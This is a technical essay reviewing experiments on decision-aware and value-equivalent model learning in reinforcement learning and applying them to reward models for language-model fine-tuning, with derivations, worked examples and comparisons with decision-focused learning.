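*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) measured the mismatch on two standard tasks. In cartpole, a cart moves from side to side to keep a pole upright, and in half-cheetah, a two-legged body has to run. The controller, PETS, plans with the model instead of using a trained policy. At each step it simulates many sequences of actions and carries out the start of the best one. Lambert and colleagues collected 1,000 models for cartpole and 2,400 for half-cheetah, and compared the likelihood each model assigned to recorded transitions with the average reward the controller earned using that model over ten trials.

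The strength of the link depended on the transitions used to measure it. On transitions from expert runs, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward. The trend weakened on data that covered more of the state space, and there was no clear trend on data spread over all of it. PETS's own runs overlap little with that wider data, so the last test largely measured accuracy in states the controller seldom visits. Some of the weakness also came from the scoring method, since scoring models on whole trajectories instead of shuffled transitions strengthened the relationship a little.

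A second experiment tracked 50 cartpole models of each type as they trained on data from the whole state space. For the models that predict a probability distribution, reward peaked at a very different point in training from where validation loss was lowest. Reward eventually fell while validation loss was still slowly improving, even after 500 passes through the data. However, the error on PETS's own runs began to rise before reward fell, so checking that data would have given some warning in this simple task.

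Lambert and colleagues showed that two models can do equally well on the standard test, validation likelihood, and still differ greatly as controllers. They started with a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180. They then adjusted its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the reward as low as possible, with a large penalty if the validation likelihood dropped. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. Because they deliberately searched for a bad model, the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces one.

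They also tried a simple remedy, giving transitions more weight the closer they lay to an expert trajectory. This improved cartpole performance with small datasets, but results became more variable with larger ones. The controller did worse when all the training points lay very close to the expert trajectory, because the model was no help once the controller strayed from it. The method also requires the expert trajectory in advance, which is usually what one is trying to find.

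### Models that are too small

Grimm and colleagues tested value equivalence with restricted models on tasks including Catch, in which the player moves a paddle under a falling ball, and Four Rooms, a small maze. They required each action's transition table to be the product of two thin matrices that share a dimension $k$. For 100 states, a full table has 10,000 entries, but with $k=10$ the two matrices have 2,000 in total.

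The researchers gathered data by acting at random, then trained one model by maximum likelihood and another by value equivalence. The set of policies used for value equivalence contained one policy for each action, and the set of functions contained the true value functions of randomly generated policies. They planned with each model, tested the resulting policies in the real environment, and repeated the whole experiment 30 times. The value-equivalent models produced better policies at every setting reported in the main comparison, with the largest gap under the tightest restrictions. According to Wei and colleagues, performance also improved as the set of functions grew.

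A designer normally has no access to true value functions, so Grimm and colleagues ran a second comparison with functions that the agent could represent. In Catch, these were the features it used to estimate values. In cartpole, where neural networks represented both the model and the values, the functions were randomly generated networks. Value equivalence still performed better, in some cases by a wide margin.

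Abachi and colleagues saw a similar pattern with policy-aware model learning (PAML), which matches policy gradients. They used problems with only two or three states, where they could calculate every quantity exactly, and limited capacity by capping the size of the model's parameters. As they lowered the cap, the policies from the likelihood model got much worse, while those from the gradient-matching model held up better. With a loose cap, the two performed alike. These experiments have no sampling error, so the difference must come from the loss.

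Nikishin and colleagues went further with optimal model design, which trains the model to improve the result of planning with it. In one cartpole experiment, a model with a single unit in each hidden layer still led to the maximum return of 500, even though it predicted unrealistic positions for the cart and almost no change in its velocity. A likelihood model of the same size used its capacity to fit the fluctuations in velocity and led to much lower returns. The models from optimal model design had higher squared error on the next state than randomly initialised ones. Yet the value estimates were trained only on the model's predictions, so these must have contained the information the controller needed.

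In this version of the method, Nikishin and colleagues trained the model to reduce the Bellman error (the gap between a value estimate and its updated value) on real transitions, instead of maximising return directly. Directly maximising return is the most literal form of decision-aware training, but they found that it took more samples, even in a task as simple as cartpole.

Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a harder task, Hopper, in which a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling. They started from model-based policy optimization (MBPO), an established method that trains a policy mostly on short simulated runs, and replaced the model's loss with their own loss, VaGraM, which weights prediction errors by the slope of the value function. If the value changes twice as fast with one joint angle as with another,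 an error in the first counts four times as much as an equal error in the second.

With MBPO's usual networks of four layers of 200 units, the two losses did equally well. With two layers of 64 units, the likelihood model could not keep the robot upright even briefly, while VaGraM lost little of its original return. Both results held over 16 runs.

But VaGraM also replaced MBPO's probabilistic model with a deterministic one. When Voelcker and colleagues trained a small deterministic model on ordinary squared error, it did much better than the probabilistic one, although it became unstable late in training. VaGraM still scored consistently higher than this fairer baseline, so the value weighting helped, but less than the original comparison suggested.

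### Inputs that have nothing to do with the task

Irrelevant inputs also use up model capacity, because maximum likelihood trains the model to predict them along with everything else. Voelcker and colleagues added extra signals to Hopper's observations that followed complicated rules of their own and affected neither the robot nor the reward. With five of these signals, VaGraM and maximum likelihood both did about as well as before. With 15, VaGraM earned far more reward than maximum likelihood. With 20, neither could reliably keep the robot upright. The deterministic model trained on squared error also failed when there were many extra signals, so the choice between a deterministic and a probabilistic model does not explain VaGraM's gain here.

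VaGraM ignores an input only if the value function has already learned that the input doesn't matter. With 20 distractions, the limited data was no longer enough for the value function to learn which inputs were irrelevant, so the method failed.

Nikishin and colleagues added random noise to the state in cartpole and found that optimal model design withstood it better than maximum likelihood did. They also tested the value-equivalence loss of Grimm and colleagues, with policies and functions fixed in advance, and it failed with any noise input. A likely reason is that functions chosen in advance vary with the noise, so the model has to predict the noise as well. The original experiments used tasks without noise, so they could not have revealed this failure.

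PAML's results also depended on the number of irrelevant inputs. Abachi and colleagues tested it on a linear control problem with quadratic costs, using a basic policy-gradient planner. Maximum likelihood learned faster than PAML when there were no irrelevant inputs, but PAML overtook it as they added them.

### Models that are large enough

Most of these advantages disappeared with full-sized networks on ordinary benchmarks. When Abachi and colleagues paired PAML with an actor-critic method, which trains a policy and a value function together, it performed about the same as maximum likelihood on several continuous control tasks. Adding irrelevant or redundant inputs to a pendulum task did not bring the advantage back. One explanation they offered is that it is unclear how to limit a neural network's capacity as they had limited that of the tiny models. The other is that the planner used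 the model to look only one step ahead, where a likelihood model may be good enough to hide any difference.

VaGraM's record on standard benchmarks is mixed. It matched MBPO on half-cheetah and on Walker, a two-legged walking task, but was unstable on Ant, a four-legged one. These are corrected results, because Voelcker and colleagues found a bug in the code behind their first published figures. On Ant, the slope of the value function varied greatly from one data point to the next, and capping the steepest 5% did not keep training stable. A normalisation method fixed Ant but lowered returns on half-cheetah and Walker.

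VaGraM also needed a change in how the value function was trained. MBPO's code trains it only on simulated data, but in VaGraM the model and the value function depend on each other, so errors in one could add to errors in the other. Voelcker and colleagues therefore began with only real data and raised the simulated share to 95% over the first 40,000 real steps.

Iterative VAML, the loss that VaGraM approximates, did worse still. Voelcker and colleagues tested it on a pendulum, using a series of value functions saved while a model-free agent learned the task. With a linear model, it achieved the lowest value error of the losses they compared. With a network of 16 hidden units, it fitted the first value function but diverged rapidly once the value function changed. The model had learned to predict states that had the right value but that no real pendulum could reach. The next value function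 assigned those states different values, and training didn't recover.

Adding a small amount of ordinary squared error was enough to make iterative VAML work on the pendulum. On cartpole, which needs finer control, the combination still failed to keep the pole balanced. A simpler scheme, which weighted whole transitions by their value, failed even on the pendulum. Weighting a transition as a whole gives the model no information about which parts of the state to get right.

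Lovatto (2020), in *Decision-Aware Model Learning for Actor-Critic Methods*, found similarly discouraging results for value-aware training in continuous control. Maximum likelihood often led to better performance and used less computation. Adding a decision-aware loss in case the model is too small is therefore risky, because the loss can make an adequate model worse when the value estimates are poor.

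### Models with a deliberate bias

Other methods deliberately bias the model to protect or encourage the policy. One of them, LAMPS, by Vemula and colleagues, mixes optimism with pessimism. Wei and colleagues report that it achieved higher returns than MBPO with fewer environment steps on four tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator.

RAMBO, which Rigter and colleagues proposed in 2022, is for offline learning, where the agent has a fixed dataset and cannot try anything out. It trains the model to maximise

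$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\left[\log\hat M(s'\mid s,a)\right]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}_{\hat M},\;s'\sim\hat M(\cdot\mid s,a)}\left[V(s')\right]$$

The first term is the usual likelihood on recorded transitions. In the second, $d^{\pi}_{\hat M}$ is how often the current policy visits each state and action inside the model, so this term lowers the value of the states the policy reaches next. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The likelihood term keeps the model close to the recorded transitions where there is plenty of data, but where there is none, nothing opposes the second term and the model predicts bad outcomes. A policy that exploits a gap in the data therefore does badly in simulation and learns to avoid it.

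According to Wei and colleagues, RAMBO had the best overall results among the methods in its comparison on four MuJoCo tasks with datasets of varying quality. It also clearly beat other model-based methods on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze. Uehara and Sun (2021) provide some theoretical support. If the model is accurate enough on the dataset and pessimistic elsewhere, the resulting policy is competitive with any policy the dataset covers.

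These results are encouraging, but they are not evidence for value equivalence itself. RAMBO keeps the full likelihood loss and adds protection against exploitation, which would be useful even for a model with plenty of capacity. Its success suggests that a model's predictions outside its training data can matter as much as how it allocates capacity within that data.

Reweighting the training data can work at least as well as changing the loss. Ma and colleagues (2023) kept the likelihood loss but gave more weight to transitions that resemble the current policy's behaviour. In their own tests on MuJoCo tasks, this beat both MBPO and VaGraM, except in one environment where VaGraM did about as well. Eysenbach and colleagues (2022) trained the model and policy on a shared lower bound on return, and their method often beat MBPO by a large margin on robotic tasks with rare rewards, such as opening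 a door. But the method also changes the policy's objective by penalising transitions that look unlike real ones. They found this penalty crucial, so the gains cannot be attributed to the better model alone.

### Large systems

MuZero is the best-known success for models trained on values. At Go, chess and shogi, it at least matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which planned with the real rules. Grimm and colleagues interpret several such systems as forms of value equivalence, and point out that only MuZero trains its model on both many policies and many functions. They suggest this may explain why it outperforms the others, but did not test the idea.

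MuZero showed that a model can support excellent planning without predicting the board or the screen. But its results don't show that a likelihood-trained model would have done worse, because MuZero differs from its competitors in its search, network and training data as well as its loss. The cause of the improvement is also unclear for TreeQN, a smaller system that builds a look-ahead search into a neural network. Wei and colleagues report that it beat a standard model-free agent on all but one of the Atari games in its tests. However, searching deeper made no visible difference on those games, so the gain may have had little to do with planning.

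Later systems have tended to restore some prediction. EfficientZero added a loss to MuZero that trains the model to predict the encoding of future states. Yue, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, credit it with the first superhuman performance on Atari 100K, a benchmark that allows only 100,000 steps of play per game. Prediction seems especially useful when data are scarce, because every transition provides a detailed target, even if the agent has seen little reward.

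Yue and colleagues built the same combination by starting with an agent that already had the state-prediction loss and adding a loss on values. The model predicts the states that will follow a sequence of actions, and the new loss trains the action values at each predicted state to match those at the real one. For the action the agent took, the target includes the rewards it later collected. Values computed from predicted states were consistently inaccurate without this loss. Yue and colleagues reported that the agent trained with it had the best results at the time among agents that do no search, across Atari 100K and the DeepMind Control Suite of simulated robots.

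This comparison is cleaner than most at this scale because it builds on an existing agent. But the new loss gives the value function extra training on imagined states, so part of the benefit may come from better value estimates instead of a better model. Yue and colleagues also kept the prediction loss to steady training until the value estimates became accurate.

TD-MPC2, by Hansen and colleagues, trains its model jointly to predict values, rewards and the encodings of future states. Models in the Dreamer line of systems learn mainly by predicting what the agent will observe. Wei and colleagues report that TD-MPC2 substantially outperformed DreamerV3 over 104 continuous control tasks, with a single set of training settings. But TD-MPC2 also uses its model to plan while acting, whereas Dreamer follows a policy trained inside its model. Since TD-MPC2 includes a prediction loss too, its better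 results are at most evidence for mixing the objectives, not evidence against prediction.

Hansen and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 on 80 tasks at once, and returns rose substantially with the number of parameters. Fine-tuning the trained model on a new task gave nearly twice the performance of training from scratch. A model shared between tasks must represent information that matters little to any one of them, so this experiment also supports keeping some general prediction in the loss.

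### Policies unlike those in training

In theory, MuZero's loss limits the error only for the policy that gathers the data, and this causes problems in practice. *What model does MuZero learn?*, an empirical study from 2023, found that the model's value estimates are inaccurate for policies unlike those it was trained with. This limits how much planning can improve the current policy, because finding a better policy requires evaluating alternatives. MuZero partly avoids the problem because its search favours actions to which its learned policy assigns high probability, where the model is more accurate.

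Abachi and colleagues observed the same weakness in PAML when they updated the policy several times before refitting the model. The more updates they allowed, the less consistently PAML beat maximum likelihood, especially early in training, when the policy was changing fastest. They saw a similar trend on half-cheetah. One option they suggest is to start close to maximum likelihood, then fine-tune with PAML as the policy improves.

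A likelihood model can also be badly wrong about an unfamiliar policy, because the policy may reach states missing from the model's training data. But it is trained to predict what each action does, regardless of which policy chooses the action, whereas a model fitted to one policy's values or gradients may have discarded the information needed for the next policy.

### When decision-aware training helped

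The controlled comparisons fit together fairly well once they are sorted by the conditions of the experiment:

| Condition | Compared with maximum likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model too small for the task | Better | Grimm and colleagues on Catch, Four Rooms and cartpole; Nikishin and colleagues on cartpole; Voelcker and colleagues on Hopper |
| Many irrelevant inputs | Usually better, if the method can tell which inputs matter | VaGraM on Hopper; optimal model design on cartpole; PAML on linear control |
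| Large model, ordinary inputs | About the same | PAML on continuous control; VaGraM on Hopper, half-cheetah and Walker |
| Unreliable or very steep value estimates | Worse or unstable | Iterative VAML on cartpole; VaGraM on Ant |
| Policy has moved far since the last refit | Advantage shrinks or disappears | Abachi and colleagues on a three-state problem |

It is hard to know in advance which row applies. In most of these experiments, the researchers deliberately made the model too small or knew which inputs were irrelevant because they had added them. The networks were also tiny by current standards and all the tasks were simulated.

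Nikishin and colleagues argue that even large models belong in the first row when they work from images, because a camera records far more than any controller needs to predict. The gains that Yue and colleagues found on Atari are consistent with that, but nobody in these studies compared the losses on the same large image-based planner with everything else held fixed. I suspect the advantage would be smaller but still present in such a test, and that a mixture of the losses would work best.

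## What value equivalence requires of a reward model

A dynamics model is value equivalent if it gives the right Bellman updates for the policies and value functions a planner will use. For a reward model that scores text, the condition is simpler because the developer already knows the transitions.

### Equal expected reward

When a language model writes, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token. The real environment and any learned version of it share these transitions, so they can differ only in reward. Write $r$ for the true reward and $\hat r$ for the reward model's score. For any policy $\pi$ and any function $v$, the two Bellman updates contain the same next-state term, which cancels when one subtracts them:

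$$\hat{\mathcal T}_\pi v(s)-\mathcal T_\pi v(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)\big]$$

The choice of value functions, which mattered so much in control, makes no difference here. If a whole output counts as one action, as it usually does in RLHF, then $\hat r$ is value equivalent to $r$ for a set of policies $\Pi$ when

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\big(\hat r(x,y)-r(x,y)\big)=0\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and every prompt }x$$

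For each prompt, $k$ independent policies give $k$ linear equations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ possible outputs of 100 tokens, so a few policies barely constrain the scores. Grimm and colleagues showed that one policy per action is enough to guarantee value equivalence for all policies. Here that would take one policy per possible output, and $\hat r$ would have to equal $r$ everywhere.

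Value equivalence for a single policy does not constrain the reward model. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt can set that policy's expected reward to any value without changing the Bradley–Terry loss or the trained policy. Only differences in expected reward between policies matter, and matching these differences across $k$ policies takes $k-1$ equations.

In principle, two policies are enough. Write $J(\pi)$ for the KL-regularised objective computed with the true reward, $\pi^*$ for the policy that maximises it, and $\hat\pi$ for the policy that maximises the same objective with $\hat r$ in place of $r$. Since $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$ under $\hat r$,

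$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}\big[\hat r-r\big]-\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\hat r-r\big]$$

If the reward model's average error is the same under $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$, training on it loses no true reward. But nobody knows $\pi^*$ in advance, and $\hat\pi$ changes whenever the reward model does.

Transitions are unknown again when the model talks to a user over many turns or calls a tool, because the next state then depends on the user's or tool's reply. If the policy trains with the real tool, the tool supplies the transitions and only the reward has to be learned. If the policy trains with a simulated user, the simulator is a dynamics model and the original definition of value equivalence applies in full. The simulator could then get a user's tone wrong without harm, as long as tone doesn't affect how well the conversation goes.

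### Which rewards lead to the same policy

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective in a few lines. For one prompt, add a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to one, and set the derivative with respect to each output's probability to zero:

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

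Solving for $\pi$ and rescaling gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose $r$ and $\hat r$ have the same optimal policy. Equating the two solutions and taking logarithms gives $\hat r(x,y)-r(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\hat Z(x)/Z(x)\big)$, where $\hat Z$ is the same sum computed with $\hat r$. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the output $y$, so two rewards share an optimal policy only if their difference depends only on the prompt, at least on outputs that the reference policy can produce.

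This condition is much stricter than the one in control. The robot's model could swap the two side rooms without harm because they had the same future. A reward model has no comparable freedom, because every output's score affects that output's probability.

Scoring individual tokens doesn't loosen the condition. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the optimal value of a partly written output as $\beta\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$, averaging over the reference policy's possible completions. The final rewards and the reference policy fully determine this value.

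*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) defines two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and proves that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, chains of comparisons connect all the outputs, and the reward model can represent the true reward, then Bradley–Terry fitting with unlimited data recovers the true reward up to a constant per prompt. That is enough to determine the optimal policy, so no decision-aware loss can improve on it. Such a loss can help only when the reward model can't fit every comparison, data is limited, or the policy's outputs differ from the labelled ones, and all three are normal in practice.

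### What a wrong score costs

The exact solution also provides the price of an imperfect policy. Rearranged, it expresses the reward as $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective for one prompt gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The maximum value of the objective is $\beta\log Z$, and any other policy falls short of it by $\beta$ times that policy's KL divergence from the optimal policy. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) proves the same identity averaged over prompts. For multi-step tasks with real transitions, *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) replaces the divergence with its expected sum over the states the learned policy visits.

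A small example shows how this cost can part ways with ranking accuracy. Take one prompt with four possible answers, and let $\beta=1$:

| | Fair | Good | Best | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Proxy A | 0 | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| Proxy B | 0 | −0.1 | 4 | 0.1 |

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines ranking accuracy in the usual way, as the share of pairs in which the preferred output has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Proxy A orders five of the six pairs correctly and proxy B only three, no better than guessing. Multiplying each reference probability by $e^{\hat r}$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the trained policies. Under proxy A, for example, the good answer has weight $0.3\,e^4=16.4$ out of a total of 18.3, so its probability is 90%.

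| Trained on | Fair | Good | Best | Poor | True reward | KL from reference | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reference) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| True reward | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 1.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Proxy A | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 1.05 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Proxy B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 1.88 | 1.27 | 0.61 |

Proxy A makes only one ranking mistake, but it is between the two answers that matter most, and its policy acts on that mistake 90% of the time. Proxy B makes three, all among answers that its policy gives less than 7% of the time.

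Proxy B earns even more true reward than the policy trained on the true reward, because it moves much further from the reference. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) makes the general point that an algorithm can have low regret on the penalised objective without having the lowest ordinary regret. Proxy B does better than proxy A on both measures, but which measure is right depends on why the penalty is there. If the developer values staying close to the reference, for instance to keep answers varied, proxy A is worse than no training and proxy B is barely better. If the penalty is only a guard against errors in the reward model, the relevant number is 1.88.

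The earlier bound holds here with room to spare. Proxy A overrates the good answer by 3 points. The optimal policy gives that answer 30% of the time and proxy A's policy gives it 90% of the time, so the bound is about 1.79, while the actual loss is 0.78. For small errors the loss is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}\big(\hat r-r\big)}{2\beta}$$

so it shrinks with the square of the error. If proxy A overrated the good answer by 0.3 points instead of 3, the loss would be only 0.01. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a related bound for estimates that are never below the truth: the loss is at most $1/\beta$ times the average squared error on the trained policy's own outputs.

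Overrating a rare answer is far more dangerous than underrating it. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the reference policy gives some answer once in a million times, and all answers are equally good. If the reward model overrates this answer by 1.4 points, the trained policy will give it more than half the time. Underrating it by any amount would have almost no effect. Yet a dataset of outputs from the reference policy will probably not contain this answer.

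One could also train the reward model on this loss directly. Differentiating it with respect to a single score gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \hat r(y)}\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\big]=\frac{\hat\pi(y)}{\beta}\Big(\hat r(y)-r(y)-\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}\big[\hat r-r\big]\Big)$$

In the direct method, the correction to an answer's score is proportional to how often the trained policy gives that answer, while in Bradley–Terry training it depends on how often the answer appears in the dataset. But if the reward model scores an excellent answer far too low, the policy almost never gives it, so the direct method's gradient barely raises its score.

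### When the reward model cannot tell answers apart

A reward model with limited capacity has to give the same score to some answers whose true rewards differ. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are cautious, with a true reward of 0, and half are confident. Four in five of the confident answers are sound and have a true reward of 1, while the rest contain a serious error and have a true reward of −10. The judges notice the errors but the reward model can't detect them, so training can set only one number, the score of a confident answer relative to a cautious one.

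A sound confident answer beats a cautious one 73% of the time, and a flawed one practically never does. Confident answers therefore win 58% of comparisons overall, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives them a score of 0.34. But their average true reward is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, and this average is what the policy needs. With $\beta$ at 1:

| Score for confident answers | Share after training | Objective |
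|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | −0.60 |
| 0.34 (Bradley–Terry) | 58% | −0.72 |
| −1.2 (average true reward) | 23% | −0.43 |

The Bradley–Terry fit moves the policy in the wrong direction, even though the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The fit matches average win rates, and a rare disaster lowers the win rate no more than any other clear loss does. The value-equivalent score is −1.2. Like the robot's restricted model fitted to values, it leaves out details that the model can't represent but gets the expected reward right.

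Finding that score is harder than it was for the robot, because the robot's data include the reward and preference labels don't. With one label per pair, the developer sees only that confident answers win 58% of the time, which would also happen if every confident answer were worth 0.34. Changing the loss function can't separate the two cases without more information, such as several labels for the same pair or ratings of how bad each answer is.

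### Matching the policy gradient

Policy-aware model learning, the method of Abachi and colleagues, requires the model to give the right policy gradient. For a reward model, the KL penalty contributes the same gradient whichever reward is used, so the condition is

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y)-r(x,y)\big)\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y\mid x)\Big]=0$$

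This amounts to one equation per policy parameter, covering all prompts together. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt again has no effect, because $\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi$ averages to zero under the policy.

The condition is weak when the policy has few parameters. In the example with four answers, suppose the policy has a single parameter that raises or lowers the probability of the best answer, while the other three stay in their original ratio of 4:3:1. The average true reward of those three is always 0.25. A reward model that scores the best answer at 2 and each of the others at 0.25 gives exactly the right gradient at every setting of the parameter. It can't rank the other three, and its ranking accuracy is 75%, lower than proxy A's.

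If the policy can adjust every probability separately, the condition again allows only a constant error per prompt. A language model lies somewhere in between. It has billions of parameters but vastly more possible outputs, so errors on different outputs could in principle cancel in many ways. They will seldom cancel exactly in training, because a single batch contains far fewer outputs than the policy has parameters. As in control, the reward model would also need refitting as the policy changes.

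### Choosing the best of several samples

Developers can also use a reward model without training a policy on it. In *best-of-N* selection, the language model writes $N$ outputs and the system returns the one with the highest score. The regret on a set of candidates is the true reward of the best candidate minus that of the chosen one, so it depends only on which candidate the reward model ranks first.

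In the example, average true reward depends on the number of samples drawn from the reference policy:

| Selection by | Best of 2 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.10 | 1.83 |
| Proxy A | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| Proxy B | 0.66 | 1.55 |

With two samples, the reward model has to order whichever pair it receives, so proxy A does better because it ranks pairs more accurately. With eight samples, the best answer is usually among them, and proxy B gives it the highest score. Proxy B overtakes proxy A at five samples. So neither reward model is better in general, even for one prompt and one way of using the scores. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives upper bounds on the regret of best-of-N selection and of a softer version that chooses among the samples at random, favouring higher scores.

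Operations researchers have studied this kind of regret for years, because companies often predict a quantity such as travel times and then compute the best decision from the prediction. The survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) describes their version of decision-aware training. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) gives an example with two roads whose travel times vary nonlinearly with an observed feature. Straight lines fitted by least squares follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so they often predict that the slower road is faster. Lines fitted to make the decision correct are far from the data but identify the faster road every time on the training set.

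Regret is hard to minimise directly. A small change to a score usually leaves the choice unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and regret jumps where the choice changes. Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025) found in *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* that smoothing the decision problem, the common fix, still leaves the gradient at zero over large regions. They recommend minimising a substitute loss even when the smoothed problem is differentiable.

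The best-known substitute is Elmachtoub and Grigas's SPO+ loss, a convex upper bound on regret. If $y^*$ is the truly best candidate, then for best-of-N it becomes

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}=\max_i\big[2\hat r(y_i)-r(y_i)\big]-\big[2\hat r(y^*)-r(y^*)\big]$$

The loss is zero when the best candidate's predicted lead over each of the others is at least half its true lead. Otherwise, a gradient step raises the score of the best candidate and lowers that of the candidate with the highest $2\hat r-r$. With all four answers as candidates, proxy A has a loss of 7 − 2 = 5 and a regret of 1, while proxy B's loss and regret are both zero. If the best answer isn't among the candidates, proxy A's loss and regret are both zero, while proxy B has a loss of 2.4 and a regret of 2.

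For two candidates with a true gap $g$ and a predicted gap $\hat g$, the loss is $\max(0,\,g-2\hat g)$. It is zero when the predicted gap is at least half the true gap, and it penalizes mistakes more when the true gap is larger. The Bradley–Terry loss for a given label doesn't depend on the true gap, so the size of that gap affects training only through how often the labels agree.

In Elmachtoub and Grigas's shortest-path experiments, the advantage of decision-based training generally grew as the prediction model became more misspecified. When the true relationship was strongly nonlinear, a linear model trained with SPO+ beat a random forest, a much more flexible method. This agrees with the results from control, where decision-aware losses helped most when the model was too small.

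Using SPO+ for reward models has two problems. First, the loss requires the true reward of every candidate, which preference labels don't supply. Second, the proof that minimising SPO+ also minimises expected regret assumes that the unknown quantities are distributed symmetrically around their mean. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) extends the proof by showing how quickly regret falls as the SPO+ loss approaches its minimum. The confident answers with rare disasters violate the symmetry assumption, so the guarantee doesn't cover the case where Bradley–Terry fitting failed.

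Mandi and colleagues also discuss a contrastive loss that, for best-of-N, is the highest predicted score minus the predicted score of the truly best candidate. Computing it only requires a judge to pick out the best candidate, which is realistic. But a reward model that gives every candidate the same score also has zero loss, so this loss needs another term to be useful.

### Rewards that count as the same

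Reward-learning researchers have reached similar conditions by asking which changes to a reward are harmless. The classic example is *potential shaping*, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is zero once the episode has ended. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this never changes which policies are optimal. If the whole output is treated as one action, shaping only subtracts $\Phi(x)$, a constant for each prompt $x$, which is the same freedom that the KL-regularised objective allows. If each token is treated as an action, shaping can also move reward from the end of an output to earlier points.

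*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues what different kinds of data and policy can determine about a reward. A policy that always takes the best action stays the same under many changes to the reward, including multiplication by any positive number, but rescaling the reward does change a policy whose probabilities rise exponentially with value, as they do in the KL-regularised solution.

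The same analysis explains why Bradley–Terry data can be informative enough. If judges make more mistakes when two outputs are close in quality, how often they make mistakes shows how large the gap is. Labels from perfectly consistent judges would show only the order. In the four-answer example, those labels would fit scores of (0, 0.1, 4, −5) as well as the true (0, 1, 2, −1), and the two sets of scores lead to very different policies. The scores would also keep growing during Bradley–Terry training, because scaling up correctly ordered scores always lowers the loss. So the method relies on judges disagreeing in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely to fit such assumptions exactly.

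They also proved that if a reward may depend on the next state, and the training data determine only its average over next states, then the learned reward can be almost anything in an environment with different transitions. A reward model for single outputs avoids this problem because appending a token always works the same way. The problem can arise for agents when a reward model learns from conversations with one group of users, or with one version of a tool, and is then used with another.

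### Distances between rewards

Exact equivalence is too much to expect, so several researchers have proposed ways to measure how far a learned reward is from the true one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, wanted to avoid judging a reward by training a policy on it. That is expensive, it can blame the reward for a failure of training, and it can miss errors that would matter in a slightly different environment. Their distance, EPIC, first removes the effect of potential shaping, then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions:

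$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance between two rewards is 0 if they differ only by shaping and positive rescaling, and 1 if they are opposites. Gleave and colleagues proved that the regret from optimising the wrong reward is at most a constant times this distance. The constant grows with $K$, the largest ratio between how often an optimal policy makes a transition and how often that transition occurs in the chosen set of transitions. For language models $K$ can be very large, because training can make a very rare output common.

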